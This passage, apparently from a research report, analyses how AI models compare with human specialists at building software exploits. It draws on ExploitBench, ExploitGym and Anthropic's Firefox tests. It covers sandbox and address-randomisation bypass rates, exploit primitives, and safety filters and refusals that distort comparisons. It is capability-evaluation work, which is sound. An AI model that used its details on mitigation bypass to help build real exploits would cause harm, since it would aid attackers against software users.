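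These records probably understate how long mitigation bypass takes, because when a defence is strong enough to make specialists give up, there is no completed bypass to time. Google Project Zero says it might not have pursued the BigWave exploit if address randomisation had worked. It has also been unable to exploit the Dolby flaw on Macs and iPhones, where an added check stops the decoder from writing outside its permitted memory.

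Triage has a similar problem. Specialists gave Ablon and Bogart estimates ranging from 0.5% to 50% for the share of crashes or triggered bugs that lead to a usable exploit. By these estimates, a developer examines between two and 200 for each one that does. The time spent on the rejects is part of triage, but someone describing a single successful exploit has little reason to mention it.

One team's output gives a rough idea of how much these omissions matter. The team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers produced about four working exploits a year. At the salary Ablon and Bogart assumed, that comes to $52,500 per exploit, 75% more than their estimate of $30,000. Failed searches, abandoned exploits and maintenance may account for some of the difference, but the team may also have worked more slowly than BUSBY or on harder targets.

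Developers also differ widely. Three people wrote about 45% of the exploits that Ablon and Bogart could assign to a BUSBY developer. Experts in one platform often have primitives from earlier projects, so a short development time may leave out work they did years before. In STAR Labs' *Summer Pwnables* (2025), the designer of a Linux kernel challenge for students expected it to take three to seven days. Three students solved it, in about one, two and three weeks. Nobody recorded their working hours, so the slower two may simply have had less free time.

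During the period the RAND data covers, software makers strengthened the defences around one area of memory, the stack, and BUSBY's developers turned to flaws in another, the heap. Ablon and Bogart found no change in development time as a result. An old total for development time can therefore remain roughly right even when the work behind it changes completely, but step weights from before the change would be out of date. It is not known whether the total has held steady since 2016.

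Newer records have a different weakness, because specialists now use AI themselves. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), a researcher describes using AI to find a Linux flaw and to speed up work on the exploit. The researcher aimed to finish quickly, even without understanding every detail. The security firm Calif reports that Anthropic's model Claude built a memory-reading primitive on its own after a single prompt.

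An evaluator who treated times from such projects as human times would underestimate both how much human labour primitives need and how much of it AI saves. A clean baseline now requires either specialists working without their usual tools or records from before those tools existed.

### The range of possible profiles

No public record gives the time human specialists spent on each of the five steps, even for a single exploit. The available accounts are consistent with very different divisions of time. Bypassing kernel address randomisation might take none of the building time or two thirds of it. Work after the first local success might take up to 71%, if the kCTF case is representative. The time spent on triage is mostly unrecorded. This evidence is not enough to determine which step usually takes people the longest.

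This uncertainty has a large effect on estimates of uplift. Suppose AI speeds up the BigWave project's building phase tenfold, except for defeating address randomisation, where it gives no help. On the Pixel 9, where randomisation was ineffective, three weeks of work would shrink to a day and a half. If randomisation had been effective, nine weeks of work would shrink only to 6.3 weeks, a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of 10.

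The AI would be equally capable in both cases. An evaluator who asks experts how many hours a human would need therefore has to specify the flaw, the target and which of its defences work, and repeat the calculation for several plausible profiles. A single set of average weights would hide a sevenfold difference in the result.

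## Benchmarks that record how far a model gets

An AI model's work is easier to divide into steps than a human's, because a test program can check each step as the model works. The most detailed results come from ExploitBench, in which Lee and Brumley gave nine models known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and recorded how far each got towards a complete exploit. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark from the same month, records only whether the finished exploit worked.

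Benchmarks that are too easy can hide differences between models. Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that this was hard to see on several older benchmarks because both models scored close to the maximum. No model came near the maximum score on ExploitBench.

### The task and the tiers

Lee and Brumley used 41 flaws that V8's developers had already patched. According to their website, they started from the V8 security team's list of flaws that people had exploited in competitions or real attacks, and removed any that depended on software outside V8. The models therefore had no triage to do. A failure is also unlikely to mean that the flaw could not be reached, which was often the reason for failure in Shehada and Qian's Android project.

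For each flaw, the model received a short description, the patch, V8's source code and working copies of V8 from before and after the patch. It did not receive an input that triggers the flaw. It could use ordinary debugging tools but had no internet access.

Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours or dollars because time and cost depend on the provider's server speed and prices.

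They checked for 16 capabilities, which they group into five tiers. The last column below approximately matches the tiers to the steps used so far.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the model has to demonstrate | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | An input that runs the code the patch changed | Reproduction |
| Triggering | 3 | An input that sets off the flaw, for example by crashing only the unrepaired V8 | Reproduction |
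| Engine primitives | 4 | Control over objects or memory inside V8's sandbox | Primitive construction |
| General primitives | 5 | Access to memory beyond the sandbox, or knowledge of where the program's parts are despite address randomisation | Mitigation bypass |
| Full control | 2 | Redirecting the program, and running code of the attacker's choice | Completing the exploit |

The grading program tests each exploit itself instead of relying on the model's account of its success. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory, the program puts a random number in memory that the exploit must return. It runs each test three times, each with a different memory layout, and the exploit must pass every time. This matters because 429 submissions contained a fixed memory address that would have been wrong once the layout changed.

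### Where the models stopped

The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier in the main experiment. A flaw counts toward a tier if the model demonstrated at least one of that tier's capabilities in any of its three runs. The last column counts only the top capability, running code of the attacker's choice.

| Model | Coverage | Triggering | Engine primitives | Beyond the sandbox | Code execution |
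|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
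| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The high coverage counts mean little, because the patch shows the model which lines to reach. Many patches also come with a test that triggers the flaw in a basic way, which makes triggering it easier for the model too. Anthropic ran its own models, including Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley to check.

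The share of flaws that a model takes from one tier to the next is a better measure of difficulty than the number that reach each tier. Failures accumulate along any chain of steps, so that number can fall even if the later steps are no harder.

| Model | Coverage to triggering | Triggering to engine primitives | Engine primitives to beyond the sandbox | Beyond the sandbox to code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
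| Mythos Preview | 90% | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 48% | 15% | 0 of 2 flaws |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 70% | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 59% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 48% | 0% | – |

All five of these models did worst at the sandbox, setting aside GPT-5.5's two attempts at the final step. The four models below them in the first table mostly failed earlier. Together, those four triggered flaws 40 times but built engine primitives only three times.

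Lee and Brumley reach a different conclusion about Mythos Preview, writing that it shows no boundary inside the ladder and that its chance of getting past the sandbox once it has engine primitives is essentially 1. But they calculate this only for the 21 flaws where Mythos had already got past the sandbox, which all but guarantees that result. Of the 35 flaws for which it had engine primitives, it failed to get past the sandbox on 14. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic fit the data better in describing the sandbox as "the next capability cliff", though they add that Mythos can escape it reliably.

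Counting single runs instead of the best of three makes the drop steeper. Mythos built engine primitives in 99 of its 123 runs but got past the sandbox in only 41. That is about 41% of the 99 runs, compared with 60% when counted per flaw.

These rates are slightly rough because an exploit can skip a tier. The website, which sorts flaws by the highest tier reached, lists 22 flaws on which Mythos got past the sandbox instead of 21, perhaps because one exploit reached code execution without demonstrating any general primitive. The rates for later steps also cover only the flaws on which the model got through the earlier steps, and those were probably easier. Mythos might have done worse than 86% at the final step if it had been able to try it on all 41 flaws.

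### How the weakest step moves

Lee and Brumley repeated the experiment with three automatic reminders. These instructed a model to submit what it had if it went 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate its work when three quarters of the turns were gone, and to continue if it stopped early.

With reminders, Mythos Preview built engine primitives for 37 flaws, got past the sandbox on 27 and reached code execution on 16. Its success rate at the sandbox rose to 73%, while its rate at the final step fell to 59%, making the final step its weakest. The final step is also the weakest if all six runs per flaw are combined. In that case, according to the website's results for each flaw, Mythos reached engine primitives or better on 37 flaws, got past the sandbox on 30 of those (81%) and executed code on 21 of the 30 (70%).

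With the reminders, Mythos demonstrated an average of 9.90 capabilities per run, compared with 9.55 without them, but it completed two fewer exploits. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show that the choice of score can change whether the reminders appear to help. The average counts all 16 capabilities equally, so the two in the full control tier count no more than the two in the coverage tier. An evaluator who uses the average therefore weights each tier by the number of capabilities it happens to contain.

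GPT-5.5's results varied much more between setups. It got past the sandbox on two flaws in the main experiment, one with reminders, and one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. With Codex and reminders together, it got past the sandbox on ten of the 32 flaws where it had reached engine primitives or better, and executed code on two. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, says GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on around 50% of the vulnerabilities, but the results on the website support 24% even for this best configuration.

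This makes it harder to accept Lee and Brumley's explanation of why the public models stopped at the sandbox. They attribute it to a limit in the models' reasoning, because the runs that stalled there had used widely varying numbers of their 300 turns. That is good evidence that the models weren't short of turns. But a model can also have turns left because it gave up, and the same model did five times better when its software kept it working. Software can't be the whole explanation either, because Mythos got past the sandbox on 21 flaws without this help. Reminders also did harm in some cases. With them, Gemini 3.1 Pro built engine primitives for only eight flaws instead of 16, partly because technical failures ended about three times as many of its runs.

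The weakest step depended on the model and on how Lee and Brumley ran it. It was building engine primitives for the weakest models, getting past the sandbox for the middle group, and turning a sandbox bypass into code execution for Mythos with reminders. All of them worked on the same 41 flaws, which would take a human specialist the same effort whichever model was being tested, so no single set of weights based on human effort could have predicted the weakest step for every model.

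Developers' training decisions may also affect how far a model gets. On a test other than ExploitBench, SecurityWeek reports, Anthropic's later model Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic presented the gap as deliberate, since it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 scored substantially higher than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's system card. If a developer can make a model weaker at one step by choosing what to train it on, a low score at that step is weak evidence that the step is inherently hard for AI.

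### Turns and money per step

The hardest step could be the one with the lowest success rate or the one that takes the most effort. ExploitBench has figures for both, and Lee and Brumley write that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last.

Their own averages don't support this. In the runs that reached each tier, Mythos Preview took a mean of 63 turns to reach the patched code, 139 to demonstrate an engine primitive and 206 to get past the sandbox. The total roughly doubled and then rose by about half. The experiment could not have shown tenfold growth, because a first step of 63 turns would imply a second step of 630, and runs ended at 300. The corresponding times, about 21, 76 and 125 minutes, also grew by far less than tenfold.

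At face value, the three stretches of work took 63, 76 and 67 turns, so getting past the sandbox was no more work than reaching the patched code. That would be surprising, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

The averages come from different sets of runs, so comparing them can be misleading. All 123 runs reached the patched code, but only 41 got past the sandbox, and those were probably the quicker runs on the easier flaws. Sonnet 4.6, for example, took an average of 178 turns to trigger a flaw but 172 to build an engine primitive, which normally comes later. The 300-turn limit also distorts the averages by excluding runs that would have needed more turns to succeed.

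The turn counts also record when a model submitted its work, which may be long after it did the work. In a sample run on the website, GPT-5.5 made its first submission at turn 141 and got credit for reaching the patched code. It then got credit for triggering the flaw at turn 188 and had a full set of engine primitives by turn 210. GPT-5.5 probably spent much of the first 141 turns preparing for the later steps, so attributing all of those turns, about two thirds of the 210, to the easiest tier would overstate the work that tier required.

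The website similarly states that costs rise roughly tenfold per tier. Its cheapest listed runs cost $0.32 for triggering a flaw, $5 for engine primitives, and $14 each for getting past the sandbox and for code execution. The cost therefore rises about 16 times at the first step, less than three times at the second, and not at all at the third. These runs also did not all use the same model. An average run cost $0.77 with MiniMax M2.7 and about $204 with Mythos Preview, so part of the rise comes from the cost of using a model that can reach the higher tiers.

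A usable profile of AI effort would need turn counts for each step from the same runs, including failed ones. The published averages don't provide these counts, but they do show that in successful runs the sandbox step doesn't take ten times as much effort as all the earlier steps combined.

### Where experts expected too little

Lee and Brumley describe cases in which Mythos Preview got much more from a flaw than experienced exploit developers had expected it to yield. In one, Lee and another developer had dropped a plan as too complex, and Mythos later carried it out. Specialists had already worked on that flaw. A human exploit for it, the subject of the talk *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, was the second valid entry to v8CTF, Google's reward programme for V8 exploits.

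In another case, attackers had exploited a flaw in the real world, but nobody had published a report on it or an input that triggers it. According to Lee's account in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026), various researchers tried for a year to reproduce the flaw without success. Mythos reproduced it and built engine primitives, but only with reminders. In its three runs without them, it got no further than running the patched code.

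Bugcrowd describes a third case, in which Mythos built the first exploit for a flaw on x86-64, the processor type in most desktop computers. The people who originally reported the flaw had not managed to build one. Mythos again succeeded only with reminders, and according to the website, it got past the sandbox but did not execute code.

These cases are a problem for human-cost weights. If specialists have tried a step for a year and failed, any estimate of the human effort it requires would have to be very large. If difficulty for humans carries over to AI, AI should then have little chance at that step. That prediction was wrong about reproducing the flaw that no human had been able to reproduce, and reproduction is supposed to be one of the steps that take less effort.

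But Lee and Brumley chose the cases after seeing the results. Nobody asked specialists to predict the results for all 41 flaws beforehand, so it isn't known how often they would have overestimated Mythos. People had already exploited every flaw on the list, while Mythos executed code with only 21 of them, counting all six runs. Some of the earlier exploits may have used a second flaw or an older V8 with weaker defences, so humans did not clearly do better on all of the other 20. Still, the flaws where people got further than Mythos probably outnumber those where they underestimated it.

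The general comparisons with specialists are also mixed. Lee read the transcripts and found the work comparable to that of a "fairly competent" browser engine researcher. Bugcrowd, which sells training environments to AI companies, rates Mythos equal to a well-trained specialist but below the very best, especially those with long experience of V8. Both are opinions about the work as a whole, not step-by-step comparisons of the model with people.

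Training data also complicates the comparison. The flaws are public, and Lee and Brumley can't rule out that the models' training data discussed them, although they saw no sign of a model copying a published exploit line by line. The flaw that nobody had reproduced is the best evidence that Mythos wasn't just recalling its training data, but it is also one of the flaws where Mythos did worst. Mythos may have done badly because it had no published work to draw on. The human researchers had none either, so people and AI may share this difficulty.

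### Kinds of flaw

The public models did best with type confusions in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. In a type confusion, the engine treats one kind of object as another. The models made much less progress with flaws in V8's just-in-time compilers, which translate JavaScript into machine code while a page runs.

Lee and Brumley explain that a WebAssembly type confusion usually involves a small amount of code in one place, and the route from the flaw to a primitive is short and well documented. For a compiler flaw, the developer has to follow a program through several rounds of optimisation, and whether the flaw appears depends on their order and timing. These differences could also make compiler flaws harder for a human developer, so the public models' results are some evidence that the kinds of flaw that are harder for humans are also harder for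 AI.

The grading exaggerates the contrast at the triggering tier. A compiler flaw often makes V8 produce incorrect machine code without crashing, and the checks for triggering can miss that, so a model may have triggered such a flaw and received no credit.

The kind of flaw mattered much less for Mythos Preview. Six of its 18 complete exploits were for WebAssembly type confusions, three were for compiler-related flaws and nine were for what Lee and Brumley call a historical cohort. They conclude that the kind of flaw largely stops predicting success once a model can reason well enough. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the historical cohort is a group of older flaws that could be of any kind. Comparing success rates for the other two kinds would also require knowing how many flaws of each kind Mythos attempted.

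Even so, Mythos completed three exploits for compiler-related flaws, while no public model completed any in the main experiment. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would have found that flaws that are plausibly harder for people were also harder for AI. Predicting Mythos's results from that finding would have underestimated the model.

### Comparing the tiers with human effort

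ExploitBench can't settle whether the sandbox is the hardest step for both humans and AI, because nobody timed human specialists on the same tiers. If a specialist needed one day to build engine primitives from a typical flaw on the list and four days to get past the sandbox, the results for Mythos and the middle group in the main experiment would fit well with the idea that human difficulty transfers to AI. If the times were reversed, the results would count against that idea, since Mythos almost always built primitives once it had triggered a flaw.

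Lee and Brumley ordered the tiers by impact, meaning how much power each gives an attacker, so the order doesn't show how hard each tier is to reach. A more powerful capability can take less work than a weaker one, as Google Project Zero found with the Pixel 10 flaw.

Bugcrowd says that getting from a triggered flaw to full control typically takes years of specialised training, and that a complete exploit for a known V8 flaw earns at least $10,000. The training time is how long people take to learn the skill, which could be years even if each exploit then takes a week. The payment is for the finished exploit so, like the bounties discussed earlier, it is weak evidence of how the hours divide between steps.

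Of the five steps, ExploitBench leaves out triage and barely tests reliability, which together took a quarter of the specialist's hours in the invented time sheet for the document viewer. Lee and Brumley did the triage themselves when they chose flaws that people had already exploited. For reliability, an exploit must work with three memory layouts on one known version of V8, but they don't test whether it would still work if the attacker were unsure of the version or if the target's memory were in a different state from the test machine's. ExploitBench therefore can't test the prediction, which follows from Heelan's conditions, that AI will find reliability work harder than mitigation bypass.

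## Experiments that change the defences or the model

ExploitBench separates the steps of an exploit by checking each capability. Evaluators can also isolate mitigation bypass by giving the same model the same flaw, once with the defences on and once with them off. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the defences, because nothing else has changed. Evaluators can run both versions with an AI model, whereas Google Project Zero's specialists could only estimate how much longer the BigWave exploit would have taken if address randomisation had worked.

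Suppose a strong model exploits 60 of 100 programs without defences and 15 of the same programs with them, while a weak model exploits 12 and then 3. The strong model exploits five times as many programs in both conditions. But the defences stop three quarters of each model's exploits, so the weak model's extra failures come from earlier steps.

### Switching the defences on

ExploitGym (Wang and colleagues, May 2026) makes this comparison on a large scale. Its 898 tasks use real flaws that developers have since patched: 520 in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has one attempt and two hours to run unauthorised code, and proves that it has done so by retrieving a secret. An AI judge checks that the exploit used the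 intended flaw.

The available defences depend on the target. Ordinary programs have address randomisation and stack canaries, which are secret values that reveal when an overflow has damaged nearby memory. V8 has randomisation and its own sandbox. The kernel has randomisation and a restriction on user namespaces, a feature that lets ordinary users reach more of the kernel's code. Wang and colleagues ran every model on all the tasks with these defences off, then reran each model's successes with them on.

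| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 (23%) | 38 → 17 (45%) | 12 → 3 (25%) | 157 → 45 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 (14%) | 27 → 3 (11%) | 22 → 8 (36%) | 120 → 21 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 (5%) | 15 → 0 (0%) | 1 → 1 (100%) | 54 → 3 (6%) |

The percentages are survival rates, the share of a model's exploits that it could still build with the defences on. The other four models together built 38 exploits without defences and none with the defences on, even though those 38 were probably for the easier flaws. The difficulty of bypassing mitigations therefore varied between AI models, even within one benchmark.

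In one of GPT-5.4's V8 tasks, the supplied input crashed only a debugging version of V8, so GPT-5.4 first had to find a way to make the flaw do damage in the ordinary version. It then built a complete exploit. The exploit failed when Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on, because randomisation and sandboxing blocked steps it relied on.

It is hard to say whether the survival rates follow the human ranking of defences, because nobody has timed specialists against each defence and experts disagree even about which target is hardest. Wang and colleagues consider the kernel the hardest of the three because other processes disturb its memory, many flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information. But Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, judge that turning a memory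 flaw into code execution is harder in a browser than in a kernel.

The results also differed between the two strongest models. Mythos Preview kept the largest share of its exploits in V8, while GPT-5.5 kept the largest share in the kernel and the smallest in V8. No single ranking by human effort could predict both results. The kernel figures are uncertain because they rest on only 12 and 22 exploits. The difference in V8, where Mythos Preview kept 17 of 38 exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27, is harder to attribute to chance, although the two models had not solved exactly the same flaws.

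Like Nebelwelt, Carlini and colleagues expect tedious defences to weaken against AI, but expect hard barriers such as kernel address randomisation to remain important. The ExploitGym experiment can't test this distinction, because all three kinds of target include randomisation and Wang and colleagues switched on each target's defences together. Each defence can be switched on separately, so a later experiment could test them one at a time. Agents in ExploitGym did sometimes get past hard barriers. In Wang and colleagues' examples, they mostly used gaps that people had already documented, as Heelan's agents had on QuickJS.

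### What else could cause the drop

Each model had a single attempt at each task, so some of its first successes were lucky. A model that solves each of 100 tasks half the time will solve about 50 in the first round and about 25 of those 50 in a rerun, even if nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues report no control rerun with the defences still off, so the defences probably had less effect than the survival rates suggest.

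Luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the four weakest models had had even a one-in-five chance of repeating each of their 38 exploits, the probability that they would repeat none would have been about 1 in 5,000.

Rerunning only the solved tasks also undercounts the exploits that work with the defences on. If a model failed a task through bad luck in the first round, it never got to try that task with the defences on. Mythos Preview's 45 exploits with the defences on are therefore a minimum for what a single attempt at all 898 tasks would produce.

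A bigger problem is that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws allow code execution with the defences off. At the midpoint of that range, Mythos exploited 27% of the exploitable flaws, compared with 17% of the full list. Nobody has published a similar estimate for the defended versions. If the defences make half of the 157 flaws that Mythos exploited impossible for anyone to exploit, it succeeded on 45 of about 79, or 57%. Its weakness at mitigation bypass would then be much smaller than a survival rate of 29% suggests.

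The kernel restriction probably has this effect in some cases. An agent without access to user namespaces can't reach certain flaws no matter how skilled it is, just as permissions stopped many reproduction attempts in Shehada and Qian's Android project. Those failures are weak evidence of how hard bypass is for AI. Some of the kernel tasks come from a Google reward programme and already have human exploits, so evaluators could use those exploits to check what is possible.

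Conversely, a defence can be on without getting in the way. Carlini and colleagues would have expected a stack canary to block exploitation of a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. But the compiler had not added one to that piece of code, and FreeBSD doesn't randomise its kernel's address, so Mythos Preview didn't have to bypass either defence. Some of the surviving exploits in ExploitGym may also have worked without bypassing the defences that were on. A survival rate counts these cases together with true bypasses, and only inspecting each exploit can separate them.

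The survival rates also leave out a real attacker's option to switch to a different flaw. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them. For Mythos Preview, the figures were 226 and 157. In the remaining tasks, the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was unexploitable and searched for another. Wang and colleagues exclude these exploits so that every model faces the same flaws, but an attacker would use them. If an agent can swap a hard flaw for an easier one, the hours a specialist would need for the original flaw are a poor guide to how much work the agent has to do.

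### Whether more time helps

A defence that adds ninety minutes of work can seem impossible to bypass when the time limit is two hours. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how extra time changes the survival rates, but they did give two models six hours per task with the defences off.

Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within 30 minutes and then made almost no progress, although it kept working. In the two-hour experiment, its successful runs took an average of 18 minutes, while its runs overall averaged 67. It spent a lot of time on attempts that failed, as one would expect of a model that is weak at long debugging.

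Mythos Preview added exploits quickly in the first hour and was still adding them well after two hours, with no clear plateau. The expectation that AI can't sustain long debugging therefore fits Opus 4.6 much better than Mythos. But the curves count only finished exploits, so they don't show whether Mythos spent the later hours debugging, building primitives or waiting for software to compile.

All the two-hour runs together exploited 190 different flaws, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Since Opus 4.6 hardly improved, Mythos probably exploited most of the additional 49. Some of these may be due more to a second attempt than to the extra time.

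Opus 4.7's main problem was that it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable, which more time would not have fixed. As a result, it spent an average of only 14 minutes on each task. It solved seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake. This is a failure of triage, or perhaps of persistence, but the benchmark was supposed to test exploit building. Opus 4.6 also had a low total score, but for a different reason.

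The time limit also affects comparisons between later models. On a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, Anthropic found that Opus 5 approached Mythos 5's results with a two-hour limit. The newsletter review *Claude Opus 5* by thezvi points out that Opus 5 fell further behind with a six-hour limit.

### The same Firefox flaws, different models

Anthropic has tested a series of models on a fixed set of flaws in Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 found the flaws, and Mozilla patched them in Firefox 148. In the original exercise, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Both exploits were crude, and Anthropic says they worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox.

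Anthropic then turned the exercise into a standard test. The model receives 50 groups of crashes and has to choose one that it can develop into an exploit, so the test includes triage as well as exploit building. It still leaves out the sandbox. The model makes five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. An attempt earns half credit for partial control of the program and full credit for an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere.

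Opus 4.6 achieved at least partial control in 38 of 250 attempts (15.2%), according to *Section 3*, an unofficial transcription of the charts in Anthropic's system card. The next table uses the published counts for four stronger models.

| Model | No control | Partial control only | Full exploit | Share of attempts with any control that became full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78 | 150 | 22 | 13% |
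| Opus 5 | 32 | 87 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 40 | 29 | 181 | 86% |
| Mythos 5 | 25 | 4 | 221 | 98% |

The most common point of failure changed from model to model. Opus 4.6 mostly failed to get any control. Opus 4.8 usually got partial control but rarely finished the exploit. Mythos 5 almost always finished once it had partial control, so most of its few failures came earlier. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 245 of 250 attempts.

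On this test, an attacker would need an average of about 11 attempts per full exploit with Opus 4.8, about two with Opus 5, and barely more than one with Mythos 5.1.

Some of the later improvement may be due to memorization, because Anthropic had published an account of how Opus 4.6 built one of the exploits, and newer models could have been trained on it. Memorization is less likely to explain the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, since both came after that account.

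The 250 attempts are also much less varied than they appear. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used one of the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes it started from. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those two flaws. According to *Section 3*, Mythos still achieved at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, but its rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

Without the two easiest flaws, Mythos therefore finished about 5% of the attempts in which it gained some control, down from 86% with them, although the model, defences and instructions were the same. Finishing the exploit had been one of its strengths and was now its main weakness. Across both versions of the experiment, it used four distinct flaws to achieve code execution, compared with one for Opus 4.6. That is a real improvement, but a far smaller one than the difference between 181 exploits and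 two.

Removing the two easy flaws raised the success rate of Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, from 4.4% to 12.0%, counting partial control. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggests that Sonnet recognised the two flaws as the best candidates but couldn't turn them into primitives. When they were gone, it explored the others and had more success. If this is right, good triage led Sonnet to flaws it couldn't exploit. A weighted average of separate step scores wouldn't show this, because better triage always raises the average, whatever the model does next.

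Evaluators comparing models also have to separate a model's skill from its tendency to refuse requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for exploit development, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). But it also completed 95% of the requests in an OpenAI test of sensitive security work, compared with 1.5% for the standard version of GPT-5.6 with its guardrails on. When Wang and colleagues switched on OpenAI's default safety filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent had used any tools. Unless evaluators remove such filters from both models, the comparison may mostly measure the filters.

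### Finding flaws compared with exploiting them

Epoch AI tried to find out whether Mythos Preview's improvement was specific to exploit development. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into an index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

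Epoch AI could not identify a comparable jump in models' ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using it, so the model and the amount of searching changed at the same time. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

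The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, received five reports of flaws from Mythos. One described a real but minor flaw, and the other four were false. Epoch AI sees this as evidence that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl has few flaws left.

Anthropic's internal tests come closer to a controlled comparison. In one, each model searched for flaws from roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Mythos also gained full control of a program's execution on ten targets, which the older models never did. This suggests that Mythos improved at both finding flaws and exploiting them, but more clearly at exploiting them.

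In a later version with about 830 starting points, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 found flaws at similar rates, between 78.7% and 80.0%, and took full control of 4, 13 and 17 targets respectively. The similar rates may mean that these models have found nearly everything the test contains, in which case it can no longer measure differences in their ability to find flaws. Mythos 5.1 took full control of only about 2% of the targets, despite its 98% on Firefox. In this test it had to find the flaws itself in patched software, where an easy route to full control was probably much rarer.

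The security company Forescout repeated four small tasks it had given to AI models a year earlier. In 2025, 55% of 50 models failed at finding flaws and 93% failed at building exploits. In 2026, all eight models found the flaws, four built the easier exploit and two built the harder one. The setup also changed, from a researcher carrying out the models' instructions by hand to the models working as agents. Forescout also chose the new models partly for their good results elsewhere.

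Differences among the eight 2026 models are more informative. Kimi K2.5 built both exploits, but when Forescout asked it to find serious flaws in a real network program, all five of its runs reported flaws that didn't exist or weren't exploitable. DeepSeek 3.2 found a real flaw in one of five runs but couldn't build even the easier exploit. The two models therefore had trouble with different steps, though five runs are few and the exploit tasks were much simpler than the real program.

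### Keeping weights up to date

On Firefox, 150 of Opus 4.8's 228 failures came after it had gained partial control. A prediction based on that result of where the next models would fail would have held for Opus 5 but not for Mythos 5, which had only four of its 29 failures after gaining partial control. Fixed human-cost weights would also have missed this change.

Evaluators who use the weights to add up time savings therefore need to remeasure the speed-ups for each model. They also need a varied set of flaws, because removing two Firefox flaws changed Mythos Preview's profile more than switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 changed the results on the full set.

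The strongest models now have little room to improve on the Firefox test, so any remaining weakness probably lies in work the test leaves out, such as escaping the browser's sandbox. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws and primitives in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, but didn't build a complete chain of exploits by itself. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to build an attack that runs from a web page to the operating system's kernel. The model built the first part without help, then extended it with the researchers.

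## Costs and failures of AI agents in complete exploit projects

Benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym start from preselected flaws. A complete project also involves sorting through flaws that lead nowhere and paying for failed attempts. The most detailed public record of those costs comes from Shehada and Qian's Android project, because they logged what the model cost at each stage, including for flaws that never yielded an exploit.

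### The Android cost profile

The project began with 10,301 flaws in the Linux kernel that became public between January 2024 and September 2026. A simple non-AI filter discarded the ones in code that an ordinary Android app can't reach, which left 1,233. A language model read the patch for each and kept 612 that might damage memory or leak data. It then checked which of them affected a real version of the Android kernel, and 152 did.

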